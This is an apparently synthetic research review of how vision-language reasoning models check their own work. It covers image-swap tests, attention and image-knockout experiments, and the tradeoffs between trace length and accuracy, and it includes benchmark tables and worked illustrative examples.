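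Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, report less favourable results for text-only models. They compared the first full solution in a trace with the later ones, leaving out cases where both were right. In the remaining cases for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, later solutions turned a correct answer wrong in 15.5% and corrected a wrong one in 5.4%. Newly introduced errors outnumbered corrections in all ten combinations of model and dataset. *First Try Matters* instead compares the first candidate answer with the final answer, and reports that Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the same contest rises from 67.9% to 70.8%. The two studies also define the stages of a trace differently, so it is uncertain whether further checking helps or hurts this model overall until someone applies both definitions to the same traces.

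Long and colleagues counted rechecks of any earlier result in text-only traces, including intermediate values, and classified about 85% to 95% of them as "confirmatory". This method can capture repairs made before the first candidate answer, which *First Try Matters* misses. However, their prompt groups rechecks that miss or introduce an error with those that confirm a correct result, so the "confirmatory" share can include harmful checks.

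They also tested the effect directly by using a program to insert an instruction to move on whenever one of three models began a recheck. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points. So although few rechecks correct anything, the models' accuracy did depend on some of them.

### Has anyone repeated the counts with images?

No multimodal study seems to have fully tested whether further checking changes the answer. Such a test would mark the first candidate answer in each reasoning trace about an image, then report how often later reasoning corrects a wrong answer or replaces a correct one with a wrong one. Ideally, it would also separate visual from verbal self-checks. Several studies measure parts of this.

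*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing whether further checking changes a multimodal model's answer. It cuts reasoning traces at different points and finds that later reasoning reinforces early predictions more often than it revises them. How much the later steps correct varies with the model and the task. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, most models were already accurate at early cuts and changed little afterwards. This resembles the text-only pattern, but here change is measured from an early prediction rather than a stated candidate answer.

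*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) finds that early reasoning can bring substantial gains in Vision-R1, a multimodal reasoning model, but that the advantage tends to level off and may even reverse in later steps. Measuring accuracy with the reasoning cut off at successive points shows only the net change, which is the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers made wrong. If accuracy stays flat between two points, the model may have changed no answers, or it may have corrected as many as it made wrong.

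*MagiC* (2025) measures only repairs. Human annotators marked and corrected the wrong steps in multimodal traces. The benchmark gives a model the trace up to and including a wrong passage and lets it continue. The "Self-Heal" score is the share of cases in which a later step matches the human correction. The researcher knows that there is something to repair, which is an advantage over waiting for natural errors. Measuring a break rate would also require giving models correct passages and recording how often they abandon them.

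*Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts* (2026) also plants a factual error in the trace that contradicts the image. Without special help, the models almost never explicitly reconsidered it. A planted error isn't quite the same as one the model makes itself, but the result suggests that repair rates in multimodal traces could be low because models rarely check at the right moment, as well as because their checks fail.

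Researchers could get the missing counts from the intermediate generations and extracted answers that Caldarella and colleagues are releasing. A judge could mark the self-checks in those traces, and comparing the forced answers before and after each one would show whether it corrected the answer, made it wrong or left it unchanged.

### What a forced answer can miss

The procedure, not the model, adds the sentence about suddenly having the answer. If the trace is cut off right after "wait, is it 40?", the model may fill the box with 40 because it is the last number mentioned, even though it would have ruled out 40 a line later. The procedure then records an answer the model would not have given without the added sentence.

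Caldarella and colleagues tested VL-Rethinker on MathVision with three random seeds, two versions of the ending and two models to extract the answers. The position of the first correct prefix ranked the questions in much the same order each time, though changing the wording of the ending reduced agreement the most. The similar rankings make us more confident about which questions need more reasoning, but the harmful rate could still differ between the two endings, so it should be reported for both.

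Forced answers are likely to be more reliable when the trace is cut just after the model states a candidate answer than when it is cut in the middle of a calculation. *First Try Matters* cut text-only traces at a candidate answer and had the model finish, and the answer differed from that candidate in fewer than 0.5% of traces. These were favourable cases, since every trace ended with the correct answer and stated it more than six times.

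Chance can also inflate the repair and break rates. Suppose a model's checks do nothing, but on 100 of 1,000 questions the model is undecided and gives the right answer half the time. Forcing one answer before the checks and one after them will then produce about 25 apparent repairs and 25 apparent breaks. That would account for all the breaks in the invented table and most of the repairs. The net gain would still be correct on average because the chance changes cancel out.

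The remedy is to sample several answers at each cut. If 5 of 10 forced answers are right before a check and 5 of 10 after it, the check probably did little. A rise from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10 counts as a repair. Always taking the model's most likely answer would avoid random sampling, but when two answers are almost equally likely, a trivial change in wording could still switch the result.

A check can also have a delayed effect. When QVQ withdrew its claim about point B in the rectangle problem, it was still far from finding the area of the overlap. Forced answers immediately before and after the withdrawal might both have been wrong, even though the rest of the solution depended on that correction. To measure such effects, a researcher can remove the check, let the model continue several times from that point, and compare the final answers with those from traces that kept the check. This takes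 much more computation, but it lets the model finish its reasoning instead of forcing an early answer.

All of these tests need an answer key, so they work for multiple-choice questions or questions that ask for an area, but not for open-ended descriptions of a scene.

### When a rare repair is worth having

Checking can be worthwhile even when the repair rate is low or the net gain is small. In the invented table, checking prevents 15 errors per 1,000 questions. If all errors are equally serious, checking is worthwhile when preventing one error justifies checking about 67 questions. That may be too much checking for a practice quiz, but not for reading a dose off a medicine label. The more tokens the checks use, the more serious the errors must be to justify them.

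Self-checks can help show which answers to trust even when they don't fix any errors. Suppose that 60 of the 360 answers that stayed wrong changed from one wrong value to another. The checks then left 875 answers unchanged, of which 575 (66%) are right, and changed 125, of which only 40 (32%) are right. An unchanged answer is only slightly more likely to be right than a first candidate (60%), so the lack of a change is weak evidence that an answer is correct. A change is much stronger evidence that an answer is wrong. Reviewing only the 125 changed answers would find 85 of the 385 errors, compared with about 48 in a random sample of the same size.

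## Testing whether a visual self-check uses the image

Suppose a model correctly reads a bar in a chart as 45 and later writes "let me look at the figure again: the bar ends halfway between 40 and 50, so 45 is right". A judge that reads only the trace would probably accept this as a valid self-check, because it confirms the correct value and seems to add a new observation. But "halfway between 40 and 50" also follows from the number 45, so the model could have written the sentence without using the figure again. Forced answers show whether an answer changed, but not whether the image played any part. A more direct test is to change the image just as the model says it is looking again, and see whether its reading changes too.

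### Swapping the image at the self-check

In VisualSwap, a test by Shi and colleagues, a program swaps the image after the model has written a complete trace and an answer. The program then appends "Wait, let me check the figure again" and a few words about ruling out a mistake, and the model continues the same response. If the model uses the new image, it should detect that its earlier description no longer fits.

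After the image swap, the program encodes the whole input again. No internal state from the first image remains, so its details exist only in the text the model wrote about them. The new image is fully available from the first word of the continuation.

The test set, VS-Bench, has 800 image pairs, 200 each from the benchmarks MathVista, MathVerse, MathVision and MMMU-Pro. For each pair, annotators took a benchmark image, picked a detail that decides the answer, and used an image generator to produce a version with that detail changed. The model sees the generated version first, which is then swapped for the original at the same resolution. Five volunteers each examined 50 pairs and found the decisive difference every time. However, they could see both images at once and knew there was a difference to find, which is easier than noticing an unannounced swap.

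In one of the failures, a model had read a bar chart correctly and concluded that the bar labelled "Burlywood", at about 8, wasn't the shortest. In the new chart it was the shortest, but the model repeated the old lengths and kept its answer. In one of the successes, the first image showed a parabola and the second a V-shaped graph. The model wrote that it had misidentified the function, recalculated the slopes, and changed its answer from "smaller than" to "equal to".

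### How often the models used the new image

Shi and colleagues tested 15 open models. Twelve of them form six pairs, each with an instruct version, tuned to follow instructions, and a thinking version, which is a reasoning model. The table gives percent accuracy on the new image, averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Model | Instruct, new image from the start | Instruct, after the swap | Thinking, new image from the start | Thinking, after the swap |
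|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1 | 46.6 | 76.0 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6 | 61.8 | 84.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 70.5 | 49.6 | 81.1 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 81.1 | 61.3 | 88.8 | 34.1 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B | 63.3 | 29.0 | 79.9 | 19.6 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 48.4 | 21.4 | 69.8 | 27.4 |

(Another table in the paper assigns these baselines to the first image. The paper's counts of correct first answers suggest that the labels in that table are reversed. The two sets of baselines differ by at most 6.3 points, so the drops remain large either way.)

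Every model lost accuracy, and the thinking versions lost more than their instruct counterparts. Shi and colleagues describe thinking models as nearly three times as vulnerable, but that ratio fits only the three larger Qwen3-VL pairs. In the other three pairs, the thinking version's drop was 1.6 to 1.8 times the instruct version's. OpenVLThinker-7B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, lost 21.8 points, only slightly more than the original model's 19.3. Larger size didn't protect the Qwen3-VL thinking models, as the 8B version lost 39.4 points and the 235B version lost 54.6.

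Some checks did use the image. The 235B thinking model had answered 675 of the 800 questions correctly on the first image. After the swap, it gave the new correct answer to 228 of these, or 34%. The old answers were now wrong, so apart from a few lucky guesses, the model must have used the new image. It failed on the other 447.

The model's repeated mistakes are even better evidence of copying. Of the 125 questions it answered incorrectly at first, it was still wrong on 80 after the swap, and on 72 of those it made the same error. A model that had read the new image and misunderstood it would more often have made a new error. The 8B instruct model made a new error in about half of the cases where it was wrong both before and after the swap.

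Shi and colleagues also varied how much of the old trace they kept. On MathVista, the 235B thinking model scored 93.5% with none of it, 75.0% with the first quarter, 53.5% with half, and 29.5% with the whole trace. The first quarter seldom contains the final answer but often describes the image. This suggests that the model reused its earlier readings of the image, in addition to any tendency to keep a finished answer.

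Shi and colleagues repeated the test on four models, this time swapping the image where the model had written a reflective phrase of its own, because a self-check the model starts itself might work better than one inserted by a program. The 235B thinking model scored 35.3%, compared with 34.1% at the inserted line, and the 235B instruct model scored 53.1%, compared with 61.3%. The models' own checks evidently did no better overall. But the phrases included words like "wait", which can also introduce a doubt about a calculation, so not every swap came at a visual self-check.

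Models also miss the change when the two images are unrelated, so the similarity of the images doesn't explain the failures either. In another experiment, the program replaced the image with an unrelated one, and a second model judged whether the response recognised the change. The 235B thinking model recognised it in 35.6% of cases and its instruct counterpart in 70.4%. These figures measure explicit detection, whereas a correct answer in the main test also requires the model to solve the new version of the problem.

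### When a user asks for another look

Shi and colleagues compared a model's self-checks with checks requested by a user. For the user-requested checks, they ended the model's first response, swapped the image, and added a new user message: "Check the image again and re-examine." The table shows how accuracy changed.

| Model | After a self-check | After a user's request |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, instruct | 46.6% | 58.2% |
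| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, instruct | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, thinking | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The largest thinking model nearly returned to its baseline of 88.8%, so it could still use the new image despite the long input. With the unrelated images, its detection rate rose from 35.6% to 98.3%.

A user's request differs from a self-check in its wording and in the markers that end one turn and begin another. With the turn markers but no request, the 235B thinking model scored 37.9%. An alarming line inside the model's own response, about an "image hash mismatch" that required a new inspection, raised accuracy to 47.8%. With a real request in a new turn, accuracy was 85.4%, so the combination of wording and turn markers seems to matter.

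The result with the turn markers is also the closest the paper comes to a test without a self-check. It is slightly higher than the 34.1% with "let me check the figure again", which suggests that the phrase contributed little or nothing. A cleaner test would remove the phrase without adding markers.

Two possibilities need checking before concluding that the request made the model look at the image again. First, a request for another look may suggest that the answer was wrong, which could make the model more likely to revise any answer. The experiment has no condition in which the same request follows an unchanged image, so it can't show how often the request would lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Second, some chat templates delete earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives. Shi and colleagues describe the old text as identical in both conditions, but anyone who repeats the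 test should confirm this in the model's exact input.

Closed models are harder to test because their interfaces don't let researchers insert text into an unfinished response. Shi and colleagues could give Gemini 3 Flash Preview only the user's request, so its self-checks remain untested. After the request, it scored 86.1%, compared with 88.5% without a swap.

### Where visual self-checks occur

*Look Light, Think Heavy* found that visual self-checks become less frequent over the course of a reasoning trace, while verbal ones peak midway. The study divided each trace into ten parts with equal numbers of tokens and used GPT-4.1 to label each part as containing visual self-checks, verbal self-checks, both or neither. Reasoning models such as QVQ wrote more of both kinds than general-purpose models such as Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

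Some of the decline in visual reflection may come from the labelling. GPT-4.1's labelling instructions count "actively describing or reassessing visual elements" as visual reflection, and one example is only a remark that there seems to be a red circle next to a box. Many traces begin by describing the image, so the first parts will score highly even if the model isn't re-examining anything. A better count would include only passages that return to something the model has already described. The labels also record only whether a part contains reflection, so a part with five checks counts the same as a part with one.

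In a second experiment, the researchers covered important parts of the images with mosaics. Both visual and verbal reflection increased, but the models seldom declined to answer (the paper doesn't give a rate). The increase is evidence that the image influenced the traces, but the extra reflection didn't lead the models to the appropriate conclusion that the image no longer contained enough information.

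The prompts may have contributed to this. Those printed for the paper's main tasks require a final answer in a box and offer no option to decline. If the mosaic prompts were similar, a model might have recognised that information was missing but answered anyway because the prompt required it. Adding a "cannot be determined" option would distinguish this from a failure to recognise the missing information.

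The timing also differs from VisualSwap. The mosaic was in the image before the model wrote anything, so no earlier text contradicted the image. The experiment shows that missing details affected the trace as a whole, but it doesn't show that a late self-check used the image again.

Most of the models in *Look Light, Think Heavy* date from 2024 and 2025. The eight reasoning models included QVQ, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, two versions of VL-Rethinker and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. In a single example, OpenAI's o3, which can edit images while it reasons, zoomed in on a mosaic, found too little detail, and declined to answer. Unlike writing a sentence about looking again, zooming gives a model a new view of the image.

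### What attention weights measure

Researchers often use attention as evidence that a model is looking at an image. The model converts the image into image tokens, each representing a small area, and places them in its input alongside the text. When it writes a word, it gathers information from earlier tokens through many small components called attention heads, which are spread over its layers. Each head computes

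$$o_t = \sum_j a_{t,j}\,v_j \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_j a_{t,j} = 1$$

Here $v_j$ is the information that token $j$ supplies, $a_{t,j}$ is its weight at position $t$, and $o_t$ is the head's output. Attention to the image is the sum of the weights on all the image tokens.

Several studies found that this sum falls as a trace grows. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) reported a gradual decline, and *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found that a model attends less to the image when made to reason for longer. The attention maps in *Look Light, Think Heavy* show a similar shift towards the model's own text.

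*Look on Demand* (2026) points out that the number of text tokens grows while the number of image tokens stays fixed, which dilutes the image's share of attention. This dilution explains part of the decline. Suppose an input has 1,000 image tokens and 200 text tokens, and an attention head always gives every token the same weight. The image gets 83% of the attention at the start, but only 31% after the model has written 2,000 more tokens.

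Total attention to the image also doesn't show which part of the image the model attends to. *v1* (2025) measured both the total and its distribution in a model that had to locate an object from a description. Total attention to the image declined steadily. In the middle and late layers, the area containing the object initially received more attention per token than the image average, but by the middle of the response it received only about 0.8 times that average. When a model writes that it will check a bar in a chart again, its attention to the chart may increase but concentrate on the wrong bar.

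Even attention to the right area of the image doesn't show that the image influenced the self-check. The tokens there may supply little useful information, or later layers may discard it. A model can also use the image with hardly any direct attention to it, because earlier text tokens already carry some visual information.

Shi and colleagues measured attention to the image over the 100 tokens before and after each prompt in 100 cases, and their results illustrate the problem. These are the figures for four layers of the 235B thinking model, apparently in percent.

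| Layer | Self-check, before | Self-check, after | User's request, before | User's request, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 1.10 | 1.96 | 0.50 | 2.49 |
| 55 | 1.35 | 2.41 | 0.65 | 2.85 |
| 56 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 1.28 |
| 57 | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 1.21 |

They conclude that a user's request raises attention to the image far more than a self-check does. The increase is indeed larger, but much of the difference arises because attention was lower before the user's request. Afterwards, attention was only 18% higher with the request than with the self-check in layer 55, and practically the same in layer 57, while accuracy was 85.4% with the request and 34.1% with the self-check. Total attention to the image in these layers therefore can't explain much of the recovery by itself. The lower starting values are also puzzling because the preceding text was supposed to be the same in both cases.

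A self-check increased attention to the image by about 50% to 80% in these layers. *Look Again, Think Slowly* reports that Reflection-V's attention to the image also rises sharply at lines like "Let's check the image again". Such increases show that more than the wording changed, but not that the image led the model to its conclusion. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that models that settled on an answer later also tended to keep more attention on the image. This is a correlation, and better training could cause both.

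Shi and colleagues obtained causal evidence by doubling the attention weights on all image tokens as the model continued after the swap. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8% for the 8B thinking model and from 46.6% to 54.5% for its instruct counterpart. More attention to the image can therefore improve accuracy, but the experiment does not show how much the smaller, natural increase at a self-check contributes. The thinking model also remained far below the 76.0% it achieved when given the new image from the start.

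### Blocking access to the image

Another way to test influence is to stop the model from attending to the image after a certain point. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, did this by setting the weights on image tokens to zero, while keeping everything that the model had already computed. They then measured the loss in accuracy:

$$\Delta_{\text{KO}} = A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{KO}}$$

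where $A_{\text{base}}$ is accuracy with normal access and $A_{\text{KO}}$ is accuracy with access blocked.

The main model was Qwen2.5-VL-32B. When it counted coloured objects and answered immediately, blocking its access to the image during the answer did not reduce its accuracy, as long as it could attend to the image while processing the question. The visual information had evidently already reached the question's tokens. When the model reasoned step by step, blocking access from the start of the answer reduced accuracy. The loss was about a third smaller if the block began after 32 tokens, and slight if it began after 64.

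Both the content and the amount of the model's earlier writing mattered. When the researchers supplied a text description that included the colours needed for the answer, blocking the image caused no overall loss. Descriptions that left out the colours did not prevent a loss. The model also depended less on the image when it wrote down the required details itself.

Relying on text instead of the image is reasonable when a model is answering a question, but it is a weakness in a visual self-check because that text is what needs checking.

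Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, removed all image tokens partway through the response in eight models. Removing them after 50 response tokens lowered accuracy, but waiting until 200 mostly avoided the loss. On WeMath, a set of mathematical problems with images, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 74.3% with the image throughout, 67.6% with removal after 50 tokens, and 73.6% with removal after 200.

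However, removal can't affect a response that is already finished, and many responses were short. On HallusionBench, removal after 200 tokens reduced the input by only 0% to 4.8% on average, depending on the model. This measure counts a response as zero if it ended before the cut or became longer than usual, so the unchanged accuracy on HallusionBench is weak evidence about long traces. On LogicVista, the input for Qwen3-VL-32B shrank by 37.5%, and its accuracy fell from 51.6% to 46.0%. The other seven models lost less than 2 points on that benchmark, so most models could finish without the image.

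A small average loss also doesn't prove that the image had no influence. As Osaka and colleagues note, some answers may improve while others get worse, and visual information may reach the answer by another route. Both experiments cover whole responses, so to test a particular self-check, a researcher would have to block access to the image from the start of that check and see whether its conclusion changes.

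Interventions like these test influence, but they create inputs that models rarely receive. Images don't normally change or disappear halfway through an answer, and a large mosaic may itself attract attention. In ordinary use, a model's earlier description comes from the current image, so the model may learn to rely on that description too much. VisualSwap therefore shows that models often follow the text when it conflicts with the image, but it can't show what share of ordinary visual self-checks use the image. Attention weights can be recorded without disturbing the model, so they are useful for choosing which checks to test.

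### A practical test for visual self-checks

A researcher can apply the same idea to the self-checks a model writes by itself, such as QVQ's double-check of the puppies.

The evaluator first marks each passage where the model returns to something it has already described in the image, then records the claim it re-examines and the area of the image that decides whether the claim is true. For QVQ, the claim is that neither corgi has its tongue out, and the relevant areas are the two mouths. The sample excludes first descriptions and doubts that concern only a calculation. Starting with claims that were correct is simplest.

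The next step is to edit the relevant area so that the claim becomes false, for example by giving one corgi a visible tongue. A person should confirm that the change is easy to see and that the question still makes sense. Another version should have a change of similar size, such as a different blanket colour, in an irrelevant area. The unaltered image should pass through the same editing software so that differences in compression or sharpness don't affect the comparison. All versions need the same resolution.

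Next, the researcher cuts the trace after the words that introduce the check but before the model reports what it sees. In QVQ's answer, the cut would come right after "But let's double-check". The model then continues from the cut to a final answer with each version of the image, ideally several times per version. The researcher can either encode the whole input again, as Shi and colleagues did, or replace only the stored image tokens, which leaves information from the old image in the states of the earlier text. Both methods are defensible, but their results may differ, so the researcher should report which one was used.

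Repeating the procedure with the cut placed before the self-check shows whether the model would have detected the change anyway. Some of these continuations will contain a new self-check, and the results should also include how many do.

The last step is to count how often the model withdraws its original claim. A withdrawal is a detection if the relevant area of the image was altered, and a false alarm if the image was unaltered. Suppose 200 self-checks, with one continuation each, give the following counts.

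| Image after the cut | Claim withdrawn, with the self-check | Claim withdrawn, self-check removed |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant area altered | 70 | 60 |
| Irrelevant area altered | 11 | 10 |
| Unaltered | 10 | 10 |

The detection rate is 35% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. The false-alarm rate is needed because a model that withdrew every claim it re-examined would have a perfect detection rate. The 30-point difference shows that the altered image influenced what the model wrote after the cut. However, the model withdrew the claim in 30% of cases without the self-check, so the check added only 5 points to the detection rate.

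With 200 checks, that 5-point difference is uncertain. If the model detected the change only with the self-check in 20 cases and only without it in 10, the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 10.3 points. The interval would be wider if several checks came from the same question. Recording how many of the 70 detections led to a correct new reading would also be useful.

For comparison, researchers can use the model's own misreadings, where the trace already disagrees with the image and no editing is needed. They can cut the trace where the model checks a wrong claim, then count how often it corrects the claim with and without the check. This repair rate may well be lower than the detection rate for edited images, since the model has already misread that part of the image once. If so, tests with edited images would overstate how often visual self-checks catch real mistakes.

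## Weighing the length of the reasoning against accuracy

A self-check adds tokens whether or not it corrects anything. Those tokens cost money and often make someone wait. To decide whether a longer trace is worthwhile, a researcher has to weigh the expense and delay against the gain in accuracy, and some popular measures capture this tradeoff poorly.

### Measures of length and accuracy

The simplest measure of length is tokens per answer, the average number of tokens in the trace and final answer together. The average should include wrong answers, because a model may write its longest traces on questions it fails. Token counts work well for comparing two versions of one model, but less well for comparing different models, because models split text into tokens differently and larger models use more computation per token. Time on the same hardware is a better measure for comparing different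 models.

Accuracy per thousand tokens combines length and accuracy in a single ratio. The table applies it to three invented models.

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Points per thousand tokens | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 200 | 250 | – |
| B | 70% | 800 | 87.5 | 20 points for 600 tokens |
| C | 74% | 1,600 | 46.25 | 4 points for 800 tokens |

The least accurate model scores highest by a wide margin. A program that answered "B" to every four-option question would score even higher, with about 25% accuracy using one token per answer, or about 25,000 points per thousand tokens.

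The ratio misleads because it divides total accuracy by total tokens, while the practical question is usually how much accuracy the next few hundred tokens would add. Moving from A to B adds 600 tokens per question and yields one more correct answer in every five questions, or 3,000 tokens per additional correct answer. Moving from B to C takes 20,000 tokens per additional correct answer. That may be acceptable for an engineer who leaves a model to check drawings overnight, but not for an app that reads a menu aloud to someone at the table.

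A frontier leaves this choice to the user. It contains every model that no other model beats on both accuracy and length. A, B and C are all on it, but a fourth model with 68% accuracy at 1,000 tokens would not be, because B is more accurate and uses fewer tokens.

*On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis, 2026) reports the data needed to plot a frontier of accuracy against time. It compares general-purpose models answering directly with the same models prompted to think step by step. The table shows results for four sizes of Qwen3-VL on LogicVista, which tests logical reasoning, and RealWorldQA, which mainly tests perception. The times are averages over five benchmarks.

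| Model and prompt | Seconds per question | LogicVista | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, direct | 0.1 | 32.59% | 65.10% |
| 2B, step by step | 4.5 | 37.95% | 60.65% |
| 4B, direct | 0.1 | 40.85% | 71.76% |
| 4B, step by step | 5.9 | 57.59% | 69.80% |
| 8B, direct | 0.1 | 40.62% | 69.54% |
| 8B, step by step | 5.9 | 55.13% | 72.03% |
| 32B, direct | 0.2 | 44.42% | 77.25% |
| 32B, step by step | 12.2 | 66.52% | 74.64% |

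On LogicVista, the frontier consists of the 4B and 32B models, each with both prompts. If a six-second wait is acceptable, the 4B model's reasoning is a better choice than the 32B model's direct answer. On RealWorldQA, the 32B model's direct answers are faster and more accurate than any of the step-by-step answers. A single efficiency score averaged over both benchmarks would hide this difference.

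### Step-by-step against direct answers

MME-CoT's stability and efficacy scores measure the same contrast. Jiang and colleagues asked each model the same questions twice, once with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and once with "Please directly provide the final answer without any other output." GPT-4o mini extracted the final answers for comparison with the answer key. The scores are differences in accuracy:

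$$\text{Stability} = \text{Acc}^{\text{perception}}_{\text{step by step}} - \text{Acc}^{\text{perception}}_{\text{direct}} \qquad \text{Efficacy} = \text{Acc}^{\text{reasoning}}_{\text{step by step}} - \text{Acc}^{\text{reasoning}}_{\text{direct}}$$

A negative stability score means that reasoning aloud made the model worse at questions that mostly require looking.

| Model | Perception, direct | Perception, step by step | Stability | Reasoning, direct | Reasoning, step by step | Efficacy |
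|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 64.2 | 57.3 | −6.8 | 29.4 | 30.3 | +0.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 63.1 | 60.1 | −3.1 | 30.8 | 26.0 | −4.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 75.4 | 68.9 | −6.5 | 36.2 | 38.6 | +2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 72.0 | 71.0 | −1.0 | 35.5 | 40.6 | +5.1 |
| QVQ-72B | 72.7 | 69.6 | −3.1 (unreliable) | 41.3 | 41.0 | −0.4 (unreliable) |
| Virgo-72B | 75.8 | 74.1 | −1.7 (unreliable) | 44.7 | 41.8 | −2.9 (unreliable) |
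| Kimi k1.5 | 62.9 | 65.7 | +2.9 (unreliable) | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 (unreliable) |

InternVL2.5-8B lost the most accuracy on perception, 6.8 points, which is a net loss of 20 of the 293 questions. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain this loss unless the change of prompt altered the result on more than about 100 questions. Of the nine models with reliable scores, seven lost accuracy on perception and the other two each gained 0.3 points, or one question.

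The scores for QVQ, Virgo and Kimi are unreliable because these models kept reasoning when told to answer directly. Their "direct" columns therefore also contain step-by-step answers, and the differences measure only the effect of the prompt's wording. For Virgo, that effect was 2.9 points on the reasoning questions, so an efficacy of +0.9 for another model may not mean much either. Mulberry has the best average of the two scores, but only because the direct prompt often produced nonsense, which lowered the baseline.

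The comparison thus failed for exactly the three models that write self-checks. A later study, *S1Arena-MM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), avoided this problem. It tested two models that reason by default and ended their prompts with an empty reasoning block, so that the answer had to come next. This guarantees a direct answer, but the answer may be poor if training never prepared the model for that format.

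The way MME-CoT divided its questions into perception and reasoning may also have affected the scores. Jiang and colleagues first sorted the questions using answers from GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-7B, and were more likely to class a category as perception if step-by-step reasoning didn't improve those answers. This would lower stability and raise efficacy, at least for these two models. Qwen2-VL-7B still lost 4.8 points on the reasoning questions after the experts' review, so the bias can't have been overwhelming.

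*Look Light, Think Heavy* compared direct and step-by-step answers from 14 general-purpose models and found a similar pattern on tasks defined in advance by subject.

| Task | Questions | Average change with step-by-step answers |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding (locating a described object) | 300 | −4.6 points |
| Knowledge questions about an image | 200 | −3.3 points |
| Counting objects | 200 | −4.8 points |
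| Mathematics | 200 | +6.1 points |
| Science | 200 | +2.9 points |
| Questions about several images | 200 | +4.9 points |

On logical and algorithmic puzzles, larger models tended to gain accuracy and smaller ones tended to lose it. The samples are small, and every model answered the same questions, so averaging over 14 models doesn't remove the element of chance in which questions were drawn. The gain in science is about six questions per model.

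One of the study's examples shows how step-by-step reasoning can improve accuracy. In a geometry problem, four angles of x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2 lie along a straight line. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered x = 168 when it had to answer directly. When it worked step by step, it added the fractions to get 15x/12 = 180 and found the correct value, 144. This calculation is hard to do without writing anything down.

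The other example is a number puzzle that GPT-4o solved correctly when it answered directly, with 3. When it reasoned step by step, it tried adding opposite numbers, wrote "Let's reconsider our approach", tried averages, then returned to the sums and got 6, which wasn't among the options. It then settled on 8 after unspecified "additional checks". Despite several self-checks, the longer answer was worse than the direct one.

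Neither benchmark isolates self-checks, though. The step-by-step prompt adds the entire reasoning, and most of the models in these comparisons rarely re-examine anything.

### The case for longer traces

QVQ and the model it came from, Qwen2-VL-72B, allow a comparison that does involve self-checks. Besides its lead in accuracy on MME-CoT's reasoning questions, 41.0% against 38.6%, QVQ led on the F1 score for its traces by 62.0 to 56.2. (The paper's introduction puts this lead at 6.8 points, but the published precision and recall confirm the 5.8 in its results table.)

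Both leads reflect all of QVQ's extra training, not just its self-checks. The lead in accuracy is also smaller than it looks if the older model may use whichever prompt suits the question. With direct answers on perception and step-by-step answers on reasoning, Qwen2-VL-72B would get

$$\frac{293 \times 75.4\% + 837 \times 38.6\%}{1130} \approx 48.1\%$$

of all the questions right, compared with 48.4% for QVQ with step-by-step answers throughout. This requires knowing in advance which questions need reasoning, which a real system would have to guess. But it suggests that a good choice of when to reason could be worth about as much as the training that produced QVQ. The benchmark's results don't include token counts, so the two models can't be placed on a frontier.

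*Look Light, Think Heavy* compared six pairs of models. The five open reasoning models gained only a little on average over the models they came from. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that they were trained mostly on mathematics. Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking, the one commercial model, gained much more, including 24.7 points on algorithmic puzzles. Longer reasoning on images could therefore improve accuracy even in early 2025, but training a model to reason at length didn't guarantee an improvement.

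*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (Chung, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence in favour of self-checks. The study used geometry problems with separate questions about what the diagram shows. Surprisingly, training on text-only reasoning improved the models' reading of diagrams. In two models trained this way, the phrases "Wait," and "But wait," were more frequent in answers that had become correct only after the training than in answers that had been correct all along.

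Chung and colleagues conclude that reflection helped the models correct their first impressions of the diagram. This is plausible, but questions that a model initially failed are harder on average, and a model may write "wait" more often on hard questions whether or not it helps. It would be useful to compare these questions with those the models still got wrong after training. If the wrong answers contain "wait" just as often, the word is more a sign of difficulty than of successful correction.

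### Accuracy at controlled budgets

Comparing accuracy at equal token budgets avoids some of these problems, because researchers can test the same model with short and long reasoning. Sammani and colleagues repeated their tests with a limit of 300 tokens instead of 1,024. If a trace stopped before the answer, they gave it back to the model and asked for only the answer, so an unfinished trace didn't automatically count as wrong.

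With simple step-by-step prompts, the shorter limit lowered the scores of the three largest Qwen3-VL models tested this way by 6.0 to 11.3 points on WeMath, a mathematics benchmark. Their scores on RealWorldQA changed by between −0.8 and +0.8 points. The last 700 or so tokens thus helped these models with mathematics but made little difference to perception. With the shorter limit, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score on WeMath was practically unchanged, and its score on RealWorldQA rose by 2.2 points.

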